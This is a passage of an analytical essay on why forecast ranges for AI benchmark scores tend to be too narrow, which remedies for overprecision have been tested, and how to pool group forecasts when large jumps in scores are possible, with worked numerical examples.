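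Giving people historical data did not fix the problem either. In 1973, Brown gave 31 people long records of the quantities they were forecasting, such as eight years of the consumer price index for a forecast of its value six months later. Results still fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the result. On the other three, the quantity had moved steadily in one direction, and a simple extrapolation came close to the result. Forecasters of AI benchmarks also have a chart of past scores, and many expected a slowdown that the chart did not show.

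### Overprecision is not optimism

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that researchers had grouped together. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than others, and overprecision is being too sure of an answer, whether it is too high or too low. People often underestimate themselves on easy tasks and underplace themselves on hard ones, but they rarely give ranges that are too wide. When people give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer, it typically does so less than half the time.

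The six Hypermind forecasts that Steinhardt reviewed were similarly overprecise, with half of the results outside the 90% intervals. Respondents to AI Digest's survey did much better, since 81% of their 80% intervals contained the result. Overprecision is therefore common in forecasts of benchmark scores, but not inevitable.

Overprecision is also hard to identify from yes-or-no forecasts. In most studies of overestimation, people say how sure they are of a single answer, and a wrong answer given with high confidence counts as both overestimation and overprecision. Similarly, the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold medal by 2025 could have expected it to be far below the standard, or only a little below it but with too much certainty.

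### Professionals with and without feedback

Experts' ranges don't necessarily contain the right answer more often than novices' ranges do. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and university students about both the IT industry and the students' university. The professionals' ranges were centred closer to the right answers than the students' but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. If a specialist's typical error is half that of a novice, but her range is also half as wide, it will contain the answer no more often than the novice's.

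Weather forecasters have done much better. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, the forecasters' 75% ranges for temperature contained 73% and 79% of results, and their 50% ranges contained 45% and 54%. Frequent, prompt, and unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, according to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, but few people get it. Weather forecasters see results every day, while someone forecasting year-end benchmark scores may get a handful a year, many of them affected by the same new models.

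Feedback doesn't always correct ranges that are too narrow. One expert predicted audience sizes for 175 film showings over more than a year and learned the result each time. The expert's 50% ranges contained only 37% of the results, and calibration improved only in the first few days. The expert did better at the extremes, with 5% of audience sizes falling outside the values the expert had called astonishingly low or high.

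### Anchoring moves the centre more than the width

A popular explanation for narrow ranges is anchoring, in which people start from a convenient number and adjust too little. For a benchmark score, the obvious anchor is the current record. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65.

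This experiment shows that an anchor can move a best guess, but not that it narrows the range. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) tested the effect on ranges directly. Participants who saw another person's estimate moved their own towards it, but they were no more overconfident than participants who saw none. Those who had to write down their own best guess before giving a range were less overconfident, whereas they should have been more so if anchoring on that guess narrowed the range.

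Anchoring is therefore a better explanation for forecasts that are too low than for ranges that are too narrow. A forecaster who stays too close to today's record will underestimate the chance of high scores and overestimate the chance of low ones, so results that fall outside the range will land above it. This fits the suspicion that Hypermind's chart of current scores pulled guesses down in the contest's second year.

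A forecast can also be centred too low without anchoring. In Moore and Healy's theory, people sensibly combine what they expected with imperfect new evidence, so their estimates fall between the two. Suppose a forecaster expected a yearly gain of 0.8 in log-odds, estimates 2.0 from recent results, and weights the two equally. She will forecast 1.4. If the yearly gain really has reached 2.0, her forecast will be too low, even though it was reasonable to give the older figure some weight when the recent results were noisy.

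### People leave out their own ignorance

Three preregistered experiments in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) provide much better evidence about width. Participants estimated the distributions of quantities that vary from person to person or day to day, such as commuting times in a particular US city. Census data gave the true distribution for most of these quantities, so the researchers could compare the estimated variation with the actual variation.

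In one experiment, 960 people who had passed a mathematics quiz were split into two groups. People in the first group picked which of five categories they thought was most common, such as a commute of 15 to 29 minutes, and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person would be in it. Their average answer was 41%, but the categories they picked actually contained 28% of people on average. The second group estimated the share of people in the most common category, *whichever it was*. Their average answer was 42%, and the correct figure was 41%.

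These people judged the variation well. But anyone unsure which category is most common should give a lower answer to the first question than to the second, because she may have picked the wrong one. The average answers to the two questions were almost the same. People who felt unsure gave lower probabilities, but those who felt confident gave probabilities that were too high even if they had picked correctly, and the two effects offset each other.

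Another of the experiments, with 594 participants, shows the same failure when people give full probability distributions. Participants who were told the median were more accurate than those who weren't, but the two groups spread their probability almost equally widely. Those who weren't told needed wider distributions because their estimates were less accurate.

A forecaster extending a trend line can make this mistake if she judges future shocks correctly but treats her estimated slope as certain. If she has five past yearly changes and forecasts three years ahead, her standard deviation will be √(3/4.8), or 79%, of the correct value under Farmer and Lafond's formula, and her 90% intervals will contain about 81% of results. Her range will be too narrow at both ends, because the true slope could be higher or lower than her estimate.

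### Too few imagined outcomes

Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, argues that people are overprecise because they neglect the many ways in which they could be wrong. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a forecaster imagines n outcomes, each a fair draw from the true distribution, and uses the lowest and highest as the ends of her range. The real result is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the outcomes are put in order, and it falls outside the range only if it is the lowest or the highest. The chance that her range contains it is therefore

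(n − 1)/(n + 1).

Three imagined outcomes give 50% coverage, close to what experiments find for 90% ranges. Reaching 90% would take 19.

Soll and Klayman's 2004 experiments fit this explanation. When people gave a single 80% range, it contained the answer 39% of the time. When they gave a lower bound and an upper bound separately, each with 90% confidence, the range between them contained the answer 57% of the time. The two requests are equivalent, since both leave out 10% at each end. If the errors followed a bell curve, the single ranges were 40% as wide as they should have been, and the ranges made from separate bounds were 62% as wide. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman suggested that thinking about each bound separately brings more evidence to mind.

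Imagining too few outcomes usually makes a forecast range too narrow at both ends, but mainly at the upper end when the rare outcomes are jumps. If scores on a benchmark jump once every four years on average, a forecaster who imagines three possible versions of next year has a 47% chance of imagining no jump in any of them. Her range may then fit ordinary years well but leave out jumps.

### Wanting to be informative, and formats that limit the range

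People may also give narrow ranges because wide ones seem useless. Someone who asks when a train will arrive would rather hear "between 3:00 and 3:10" than "some time today", even though the second answer is more likely to be right. The IT professionals' ranges fit this idea, since the professionals used their extra knowledge to give narrower ranges instead of including the correct answer more often. A preference for informative answers should narrow ranges at both the high and low ends.

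But the wish to look informative cannot be the whole explanation. Soll and colleagues paid participants under a rule that rewarded them for reporting their true beliefs, and they were still overprecise. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes an experiment that tested for overprecision without asking for ranges. The researchers varied the penalties for guessing too high and too low and recorded how far people moved their best guesses in response. When the penalty for guessing too low is three times the penalty for guessing too high, for example, the best answer is the 75th percentile. People moved their guesses less than they should have, given how much they actually knew, so they were overprecise even when there was no wide range to make them look uninformative.

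The answer format can add to the problem. Hypermind's cap on the standard deviation shortened both tails. A top answer range as broad as Manifold's 30% to 100% hides detail only in the upper tail. A calculator at Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, left out the lower tail. It did not allow for falling house prices until December 2010, more than two years after such a fall had helped bring the company close to failure.

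### Overprecision before the results are in

Forecasters' ranges can sometimes be shown to be too narrow before anyone knows the answer. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers of his website to answer about 30 questions, half of which asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no single answer could fall within more than half of them.

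Suppose ten people each forecast a benchmark score by giving a range they are 90% sure will contain it. Five of the ranges lie between 30% and 50%, and the other five lie between 60% and 80%. A score of 45% can be inside at most the five lower ranges, a score of 70% can be inside at most the five higher ones, and a score of 55% is outside all ten. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 50%.

One such question doesn't prove that the group is badly calibrated overall. Overall coverage could still reach 90% if a fifth of the questions were this scattered and every range on the others contained the answer. But a surprising result can't explain the poor coverage on the scattered question, because no result would have produced good coverage.

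The test can also compare the width of people's ranges with how much their best guesses differ. If the best guesses form a bell curve and all the ranges have the same width, coverage is highest when the result falls at the centre of the guesses. For 90% ranges to have a maximum coverage of only 50%, each person's stated standard deviation must be about 41% of the standard deviation of the best guesses. On Murphy and colleagues' expert panel, these two standard deviations were nearly equal on average, and 90% ranges of that width could reach 89% coverage. The panel therefore shows much less overprecision on this test than Carlini's respondents did.

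Passing the test is only weak reassurance, because ten people who all gave the same narrow range would pass. A failure is more informative, but Carlini's respondents were volunteers who chose which questions to answer and had no prize to win. Some may also have thought little about what 90% means. Their answers show that some people interested in AI give ranges that are far too narrow, but not how common this is among experienced forecasters.

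The test also doesn't measure whether the ranges were centred too low. In September 2025, ten months after the survey opened, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11 (Willison, 2025). Anyone who had expected AI to stay well below the best human teams for years had centred their range too low, however wide it was.

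### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is a warning. Block and Harper told some students that people are usually too confident in such estimates and asked them to take care not to be. Alpert and Raiffa also gave their students a detailed report on their results and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning the outer percentiles. Schaefer and Borcherding gave 22 students feedback over four sessions.

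Other researchers varied how they asked the questions. Selvidge asked for the quartiles either before or after the extremes. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked some people for percentiles and others for the probability that a quantity exceeded each of five stated values.

| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, unfamiliar quantities | Answers inside 50% ranges | 29% | 38% |
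| Report on results and appeal to widen | Answers outside 98% ranges | 39% | 23% |
| Four sessions with feedback | Answers outside 98% ranges | 39% | 12% |
| Quartiles before extremes | Answers outside 98% ranges | 16% | 8% |
| Probabilities of stated values | Answers outside 98% ranges | 34% | 5% |

The experiments used different questions and people, so the rows don't rank the remedies exactly. The last comparison also had only seven to nine people in each group. In a later dissertation, Haran found a similar advantage for a related method, in which people divide 100% among fixed ranges that cover every possible value. The ranges derived from these answers contained the truth significantly more often than 90% ranges or pairs of 5th and 95th percentiles. Hu and Simmons (2023) call this approach promising.

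Asking forecasters for a probability for each range of scores does not remove overprecision. In Soll and colleagues' experiment with 594 participants, people using such a method were still about 10 percentage points more confident than they were accurate. For benchmark scores, the method's main advantage is that a forecaster has to state a probability for 80% to 90%, and another for 90% to 100%, instead of stopping at a 75th percentile. The organiser still has to choose the ranges in advance, and a jump can make them useless.

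Instructing people to check their ranges can make the ranges narrower. Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to check that the range between their quartiles held half of the probability. Most of those who changed their answers narrowed the range, and only 25% of true values fell inside the ranges.

Training may also fail to carry over from one subject to another. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people improved with practice, though about a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks. The improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Practice on trivia questions may therefore do little for forecasts of AI.

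Training for actual forecasting has produced smaller but more durable gains. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training course that took less than an hour, using geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In each of four years, the trained group's Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the untrained group's. Brier scores measure the accuracy of probabilities for events, so these results don't show whether the course would widen forecast ranges for benchmark scores.

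Forecasters could instead widen their ranges by a fixed factor. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) proposes that people write down an intuitive 50% range, without trying to correct for overconfidence, and then make it 1.5 times as wide. The factor comes from the finding that intuitive 50% ranges contain the right answer about a third of the time. Tripling the width of the corrected range gives a 95% range. The proposal is untested, and it would make ranges too wide for people who already allow for their overconfidence.

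In the invented engineering forecast, the 50% range runs from 51% to 59%. Applying the correction on the log-odds scale widens it to 49% to 61% and gives a 95% range of 37% to 72%. The actual score of 79% is still outside both ranges because the correction doesn't raise the centre of the forecast, which was too low.

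## How to combine forecasts when large jumps are possible

Most remedies for narrow ranges change one person's forecast. But benchmark forecasts often come from groups, so someone has to combine many distributions into one. The choice of method can change the combined probability of a very high score by a factor of 40, even when the individual forecasts stay the same.

### Four methods and three forecasters

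Suppose the record on a benchmark is 10%, and three people forecast next year's record. Each gives a normal distribution in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5. The centres are −1, 0 and 1, which correspond to scores of 27%, 50% and 73%. Let F(x) be the probability that a forecast gives to a result of x or less, and f(x) its density at x. There are four common ways to combine the forecasts:

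- The linear pool averages the probabilities: F(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + F₃(x)]/3.
- Quantile averaging averages the forecasters' values at each percentile p: F⁻¹(p) = [F₁⁻¹(p) + F₂⁻¹(p) + F₃⁻¹(p)]/3.
- The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the densities, rescaled to a total probability of 1: f(x) ∝ [f₁(x) f₂(x) f₃(x)]^(1/3).
- The median of probabilities takes the middle value at each score: F(x) = median of F₁(x), F₂(x) and F₃(x).

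The three forecasters' probabilities for a score above 82% (1.5 in log-odds) are 0.00003%, 0.13% and 15.9%. The linear pool averages them and gives 5.3%. The other three methods reproduce the middle forecaster's curve, so they give 0.13%.

These three methods agree only because the forecasts are symmetric and equally wide. Suppose the most bullish forecaster is much less sure than the others, with a standard deviation of 1.5. She then gives a 37% chance of a score above 82%.

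| Method | Chance of a score above 82%, equal widths | Same chance, bullish forecaster less sure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Quantile averaging | 0.13% | 3.6% |
| Median of probabilities | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.13% | 0.06% |

The logarithmic pool gives a lower chance than before, although one forecaster raised hers and nobody lowered theirs. It gives narrow forecasts more influence, so the two lower forecasts pull its centre down from 50% to 40%. The median stays the same because the middle probability has not changed. If most of a group overlooks a possible jump, both methods will discard the view of the person who allowed for it.

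Quantile averaging also depends on the scale. If two forecasters' medians for a time horizon are 10 hours and 1,000 hours, averaging the hours gives 505, while averaging the logarithms and converting back to hours gives 100. The other three methods give the same answer on any scale.

### How much disagreement should widen the forecast

The linear pool's variance in the original example is 0.92, of which 0.25 is the variance within each forecast and 0.67 is the variance between their centres. Its 90% interval runs from 18% to 82%. Quantile averaging leaves out the variance between centres, so its 90% interval runs only from 31% to 69%. If the outer forecasters moved further from the middle one by equal amounts, the linear pool would widen but the quantile average would not change.

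Whether the combined forecast should include the disagreement depends on how good the individual ranges are. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, start from an identity that holds for any result:

average squared error of the forecasters = squared error of their average + disagreement.

If each forecaster's stated variance is right on average, the forecasters' average expected squared error equals their average stated variance. The average forecast then has an expected squared error equal to the average stated variance *minus* the disagreement between forecasters. The linear pool's variance is the average stated variance *plus* the disagreement, so it is too large by twice the disagreement. Quantile averaging leaves the disagreement out when the forecasters' ranges are equally wide, but its variance is still too large by the disagreement.

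The identity also limits how much well-calibrated people can disagree. In the example, the forecasters' average squared error must be at least 0.67 whatever the outcome, but they state a variance of only 0.25. On one question that could be bad luck, but if a group disagrees this much on average across many questions, its members' ranges must be too narrow. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, with 49% of its variance within forecasters and 51% between them, is at the limit. Its members' ranges could be wide enough only if the average of their best guesses were almost always right.

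Each method gives the right variance only if the three forecasters are overconfident by a particular amount. Quantile averaging gives it if their true average squared error is 0.25 + 0.67 = 0.92, which would make their stated standard deviations 52% of the right size. The linear pool gives it if the error is 0.25 + 2 × 0.67 = 1.58, which would make them 40% of the right size. Soll and Klayman's participants were that overconfident when asked for a single range, but much less overconfident when asked for each bound separately. The better pooling method may therefore depend on how the organiser asked the question.

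Disagreement between forecasters does not reveal errors they all share. If all three forecasters had centred their curves on 50%, every pooling method would give 0.13%, however wrong they were. Most of the panel's experts expected progress on FrontierMath to slow sharply, and no pooling formula could have corrected for that.

### Why pooling calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

Gneiting and Ranjan proved a more general result in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, using outcome percentiles. A linear pool's outcome percentile is the average of the individual forecasters' outcome percentiles, because the pool averages their probabilities at every score, including the one that occurs. A calibrated forecaster's outcome percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.083. Their average varies less than this unless the forecasters' percentiles always move together. With three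 calibrated forecasters whose percentiles correlate at 0.5, the variance falls to 0.056. Too many results then land near the middle of the pool's distribution, so the pool is too wide.

Gneiting and Ranjan illustrated this with a simulation in which three forecasters share some information and each also has a private piece. Each forecast was calibrated, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The linear pool had a typical standard deviation of 1.94, although it drew on more information than any one forecaster had. When Gneiting and Ranjan narrowed each forecast to 78% of its width before pooling, the pool became well calibrated, with a standard deviation of 1.62.

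The linear pool was still more accurate than any of its members. Its average logarithmic score (higher is better) was −1.92, compared with −1.99 for the best individual forecast and −1.89 for the narrowed pool. Another linear pool combined eight forecasts of maximum temperatures in Seattle, from runs of one regional weather model with different starting and boundary conditions. It was clearly too wide, but it also beat all eight forecasts.

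When individual forecasts are too narrow, the same widening improves calibration. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits Hora with showing this in theory and with data. It also notes that diverse forecasts can improve the pool's best guess while worsening its distribution.

### The case for quantile averaging, and the evidence against it

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) makes the best-known case for averaging quantiles. Averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities (the linear pool), but always a smaller variance. The paper tests both methods on economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging was more accurate both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. The second result is surprising, because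 narrowing a forecast that is already too narrow would seem to make it worse. The paper suggests that the shape of the quantile average can compensate.

Expert studies in other fields, however, strongly favour the linear pool over the quantile average. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) re-analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for 580 quantities with known values. For each study, Cooke tested whether the combined forecast was statistically accurate, meaning the true values fell between its percentiles about as often as they should. At the 5% level, the test rejected the quantile average in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in only two. In 15 studies, it rejected the quantile average even at the 0.1% level.

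Overconfidence in the individual forecasts probably explains much of this. The same kind of test rejected 74% of Cooke's experts. Quantile averaging produces an interval as wide as the experts' intervals are on average, so their overconfidence carries over to the combined forecast.

Cooke also found no way to tell in advance when quantile averaging would fail. In one study, where at most nine experts made forecasts about IQ and earnings, the quantile average was statistically accurate. In another, about oil, the experts' ranges were as informative on average as in the first study, but a well-calibrated combination would have had only about a 1 in 4 billion chance of missing the true values by so much.

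Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, compared the methods on forecasts of weekly Covid-19 deaths in the United States over 74 weeks, for the country and for each state. Quantile averaging was 5.5% more accurate than the linear pool for the national total but 5% less accurate over all 52 series. The median was 1.9% more accurate than the linear pool, and dropping the forecasts with the highest and lowest means before pooling made the linear pool 2.8% more accurate.

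However, Taylor and Meng also scored each percentile separately, and quantile averaging did better than the linear pool at the extreme upper percentiles, even over all the series. The linear pool's extra width is therefore not always in the right place. Dropping the outermost forecasts also has a drawback when jumps are the concern. In the three-forecaster example, it would remove the only person who gave a serious chance to a score above 82%.

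Knüppel and Krüger combined two statistical models' forecasts of US inflation from 1976 to 2018. Leaving out the disagreement between them made little difference one quarter ahead and usually gave significantly better scores two to five quarters ahead. The models' variances were if anything too large, so this case is very different from combining forecasts from people who give ranges that are too narrow.

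None of these studies used AI benchmarks. The closest evidence comes from the 2022 persuasion tournament, where taking the median forecast improved accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute measured that improvement across questions on many subjects, so the result doesn't show how accurate the median is when scores jump.

### Choosing by the reason for the disagreement

Without a track record, an analyst can choose a method by asking why the forecasters disagree, as *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a paper on epidemic forecasting, recommends. The linear pool keeps the disagreement in the combined forecast, which is appropriate if it reflects real uncertainty, while quantile averaging is appropriate if the disagreement is something like sampling error, which should cancel out.

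Suppose one forecaster extends the old trend in benchmark scores and another extends the faster trend since 2024. The linear pool keeps a peak at each forecast if the two are far enough apart. Quantile averaging puts a single peak in the middle, which repeats Todd's mistake of forecasting halfway between the two trends. If the forecasters instead see the same trend in a noisy chart and differ only in exactly where they draw the line, quantile averaging is better.

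Forecasts can also disagree because people made them at different times. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, some people forecast the FrontierMath score before OpenAI announced o3 and others afterwards. A linear pool of all the answers would have an extra peak at a lower score, made up of outdated forecasts. The organiser should drop or update these before pooling, because nobody who had seen the new result would still hold them.

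Quantile averaging is also the right way to produce a forecast for a date between two existing forecasts. Suppose a forecast for the end of 2027 is centred on 0 in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one for the end of 2029 is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.7. For the end of 2028, quantile averaging gives a centre of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A linear pool would have a standard deviation of 1.17, making the 2028 forecast far less certain than the 2029 one. Cooke, who otherwise criticises quantile averaging, recommends it for this purpose.

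### Extremizing and shared blind spots

Some analysts move a combined probability closer to 0 or 1, often by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. They do this because forecasters hold separate pieces of information. If two doctors each think a diagnosis is 80% likely, one from a scan and the other from a blood test, someone who saw both results should be more than 80% sure.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* includes a case where the exact correction is known. Two forecasters estimate the chance of an event that depends on the sum of three independent quantities. Each of them sees one of these quantities, and nobody sees the third. If all three have the same variance and the event happens half the time overall, the correct combination is

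p = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(p₁) + √2 Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. If both forecasters say 20%, the right answer is 0.9%. If they had both seen the same quantity, it would be 20%.

The answer also depends on how common the event is. If the event in this model happens only 20% of the time, two forecasts of 20% mean that neither forecaster has learned much, and the correct combination is about 18%. It is therefore wrong to push a low probability towards zero if it was low only because the event is rare, as jumps in benchmark scores usually are.

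Benchmark forecasters also share most of their information, including the chart of past scores. If they have all overlooked a coming change in training methods, extremizing makes the combined forecast more confident, as if their agreement were independent evidence. In the three-forecaster example, the linear pool gives a 5.3% chance of a score above 82%, and doubling the log-odds would reduce that to 0.3%.

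Averaging the forecasters' log-odds can also make small probabilities too small. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. Averaging their log-odds gives 3.2%, while averaging their probabilities gives 5.5%. The post recommends averaging the probabilities, at least for someone who has no idea which expert to trust. In the three-forecaster example, averaging the log-odds gives a 0.04% chance of a score above 82%, because the first forecaster's near-zero probability lowers the average so much.

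### Pooling cannot create heavy tails

Under the linear pool, a score of 82% has a fair chance, but the probability falls very fast beyond that. The probability of a score above 95% (3 in log-odds) is about 1 in 95,000, which is simply a third of the most bullish forecaster's 1 in 32,000.

The tail of a linear pool always has the same shape as the tail of its heaviest-tailed forecast, because far enough out that forecast supplies nearly all of the pool's probability (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019, *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*). If every forecast has thin tails, so does the pool. The other methods cannot produce a heavy tail from thin-tailed forecasts either. The quantile average and the median never give a high score a larger chance than every individual forecast does, and the logarithmic pool's density is never more than a constant times the linear pool's.

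A linear pool or a quantile average has a heavy tail if any one of its forecasts does, however small that forecast's weight. The median of three forecasts has a heavy tail only if at least two of them do, and a logarithmic pool has a thin tail if even one of its forecasts is a normal curve. An analyst who wants a heavy tail therefore has to put it into the forecasts or add it afterwards.

The first option is to replace the normal curves with Student t curves, which Farmer and Lafond's formula already recommends for short records. The second is to add a jump scenario. Suppose the three forecasts describe next year without any new training method, and there is a 10% chance of a method that raises the score by a further 2 in log-odds. With quantile averaging, the curve for the jump scenario is centred on 2 and gives an 84% chance of a score above 82%. The combined chance is then

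0.9 × 0.13% + 0.1 × 84% = 8.5%.

| Forecast | Chance of a score above 82% | Chance of a score above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | 0.13% | 1 in a billion |
| Linear pool | 5.3% | 0.001% |
| Quantile average of t curves (3 degrees of freedom) | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Linear pool of t curves | 3.3% | 0.15% |
| Quantile average with a 10% jump scenario | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| Linear pool with a 10% jump scenario | 11.5% | 1.7% |

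The t curves have the same standard deviation as the normal curves, so they lower the linear pool's chance of a score above 82%, but they raise its chance of a score above 95% more than a hundredfold. The jump scenario raises both chances. A mixture of bell curves still has thin tails, but this matters only for scores far above 95%.

Adding a jump scenario can count the same jump twice. The most bullish forecaster, for example, may have chosen 73% because she already expects a new method. The organiser can avoid this by asking each person for a forecast that assumes no such method, and separately for the chance and size of a jump. Answers about the jump will probably vary a lot, and averaging the probabilities directly keeps a minority's concern in the combined forecast.

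The 10% weight is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. Lowering the weight to 5% reduces the quantile average's probability of a score above 82% from 8.5% to 4.3%. Without a reliable estimate of how often benchmark scores jump, the weight has to come from judgement and a few past cases.

### What scoring rules reward in the tails

An analyst could instead use past results to decide whether to include a jump scenario. Two common proper scoring rules treat extreme results very differently.

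The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the result. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the squared distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the result y:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 for scores at or above the result and 0 below it. A higher logarithmic score is better, but a lower CRPS is better. The table scores the quantile average with and without the 10% jump scenario.

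| Result | Log score, no jump scenario | Log score, jump scenario | CRPS, no jump scenario | CRPS, jump scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 95% | −18.2 | −4.5 | 2.72 | 2.39 |

If the result is 95%, the jump scenario improves the logarithmic score by 13.7 points but the CRPS by only 12%. When the result is far from the centre of the forecast, the CRPS grows in proportion to the distance between them, so it depends mainly on where most of the forecast's probability was. If every result were either 50% or 95%, the jump scenario would improve the average logarithmic score if 95% came up more often than about once in 130 forecasts, but it would improve the average CRPS only if 95% came up more often than about once in 12.

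This sensitivity makes the logarithmic score better at detecting missing tails, but also erratic, because one extreme result can outweigh a hundred ordinary ones. Until such a result occurs, the forecaster without a jump scenario leads by 0.1 points per question. Many combination methods weight forecasters by their past scores, so several years without a jump will shift weight towards those who ruled one out.

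Neither score can establish the shape of the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb proved this for every proper scoring rule with a simple construction. Take the true distribution, which has a thin tail, and replace a fraction λ of it with a heavy-tailed one. The mixture has a heavy tail however small λ is. Yet its average score differs from the best possible by at most

λ/(1 − λ) × C,

where C is a constant that depends on the two distributions. If λ is one in a million, the two forecasts have completely different tails and practically the same average score.

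The theorem rules out checking the shape of a tail, which describes results arbitrarily far out. Brehmer and Strokorb note that a high percentile is easier to evaluate. Most people who use a benchmark forecast want to know something like the chance of a score above 90%, which analysts can evaluate directly. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that rare events can still require large samples.

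### Correcting a combined forecast from its record

If a group has a long enough forecasting record, an analyst can use it to correct the group's combined forecast, for example with a spread-adjusted linear pool, which multiplies the width of each individual forecast by a factor c before pooling. In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, c was below 1 (0.78) because the forecasters were calibrated. Overconfident forecasters would need a larger c, possibly above 1.

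The spread adjustment cannot remove location bias because it leaves each forecast's median in place. The beta-transformed linear pool can correct this bias by replacing the pool's cumulative probability F(x) with B(F(x)), where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution that the analyst fits to past results. Suppose earlier results had fallen, on average, at the 67th percentile of the pool, and the best fit was B(u) = u². In the three-forecaster example, the chance of a score above 50% would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of a score above 82% would rise from 5.3% to 10.4%.

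The correction doesn't make thin tails heavy, and it needs a lot of data. Gneiting and Ranjan fitted theirs to 500 or more past cases. On the Covid-19 forecasts, the beta transformation improved on the linear pool by 14.6% for the national total but was 1.4% less accurate over all series. With about 170 quarters of inflation data, Knüppel and Krüger found that it was not significantly better than leaving out the disagreement. Gneiting and Ranjan accept that the plain linear pool may be the best choice when data are scarce.

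AI benchmarks provide a handful of results a year, and forecasts have been sometimes too low and sometimes too high. A correction fitted to MATH and MMLU in 2022 would have raised the AI Digest respondents' forecast for SWE-bench Verified in 2025, which was already too high.

### Does widening everything make forecasts useless?

A forecast that next year's score will be somewhere between 5% and 99% will almost certainly be right, but it won't help anyone plan. If forecasters widen their ranges after every surprise, the ranges will end up too wide to be useful.

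The usual reply is that forecasters should aim for the narrowest distribution that is still calibrated, which *Combining Predictive Distributions* describes as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. This is correct, because a narrow range that is often wrong is worse than useless to someone who relies on it. But it doesn't show how much usefulness a forecaster has to give up to stay calibrated.

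Forecasters can allow for jumps without making their forecasts much worse, if they add the probability where jumps would land. The table compares two ways of changing the quantile average in the example.

| Forecast | Middle half of the distribution | Chance above 82% | Chance below 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% to 58% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Standard deviation doubled | 34% to 66% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
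| 10% jump scenario added | 43% to 62% | 8.5% | 0.12% |

Doubling the standard deviation makes the middle half of the forecast twice as wide in log-odds and assigns a substantial chance to very low scores, which nobody had a reason to expect. Adding the jump scenario raises the chance of very high scores and barely changes the rest of the forecast. If the result is 50%, doubling the standard deviation lowers the logarithmic score by 0.69 points, while adding the jump scenario lowers it by 0.11.

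The objection to linear pooling is stronger when the individual forecasts are already wide enough. The AI Digest respondents' ranges for benchmark scores had good coverage, which suggests they were about the right width. If they were, a linear pool of these forecasts would be too wide in the middle. The pool could still leave out the possibility of a large jump, because large jumps would mostly fall above the 80% intervals that the survey tested.
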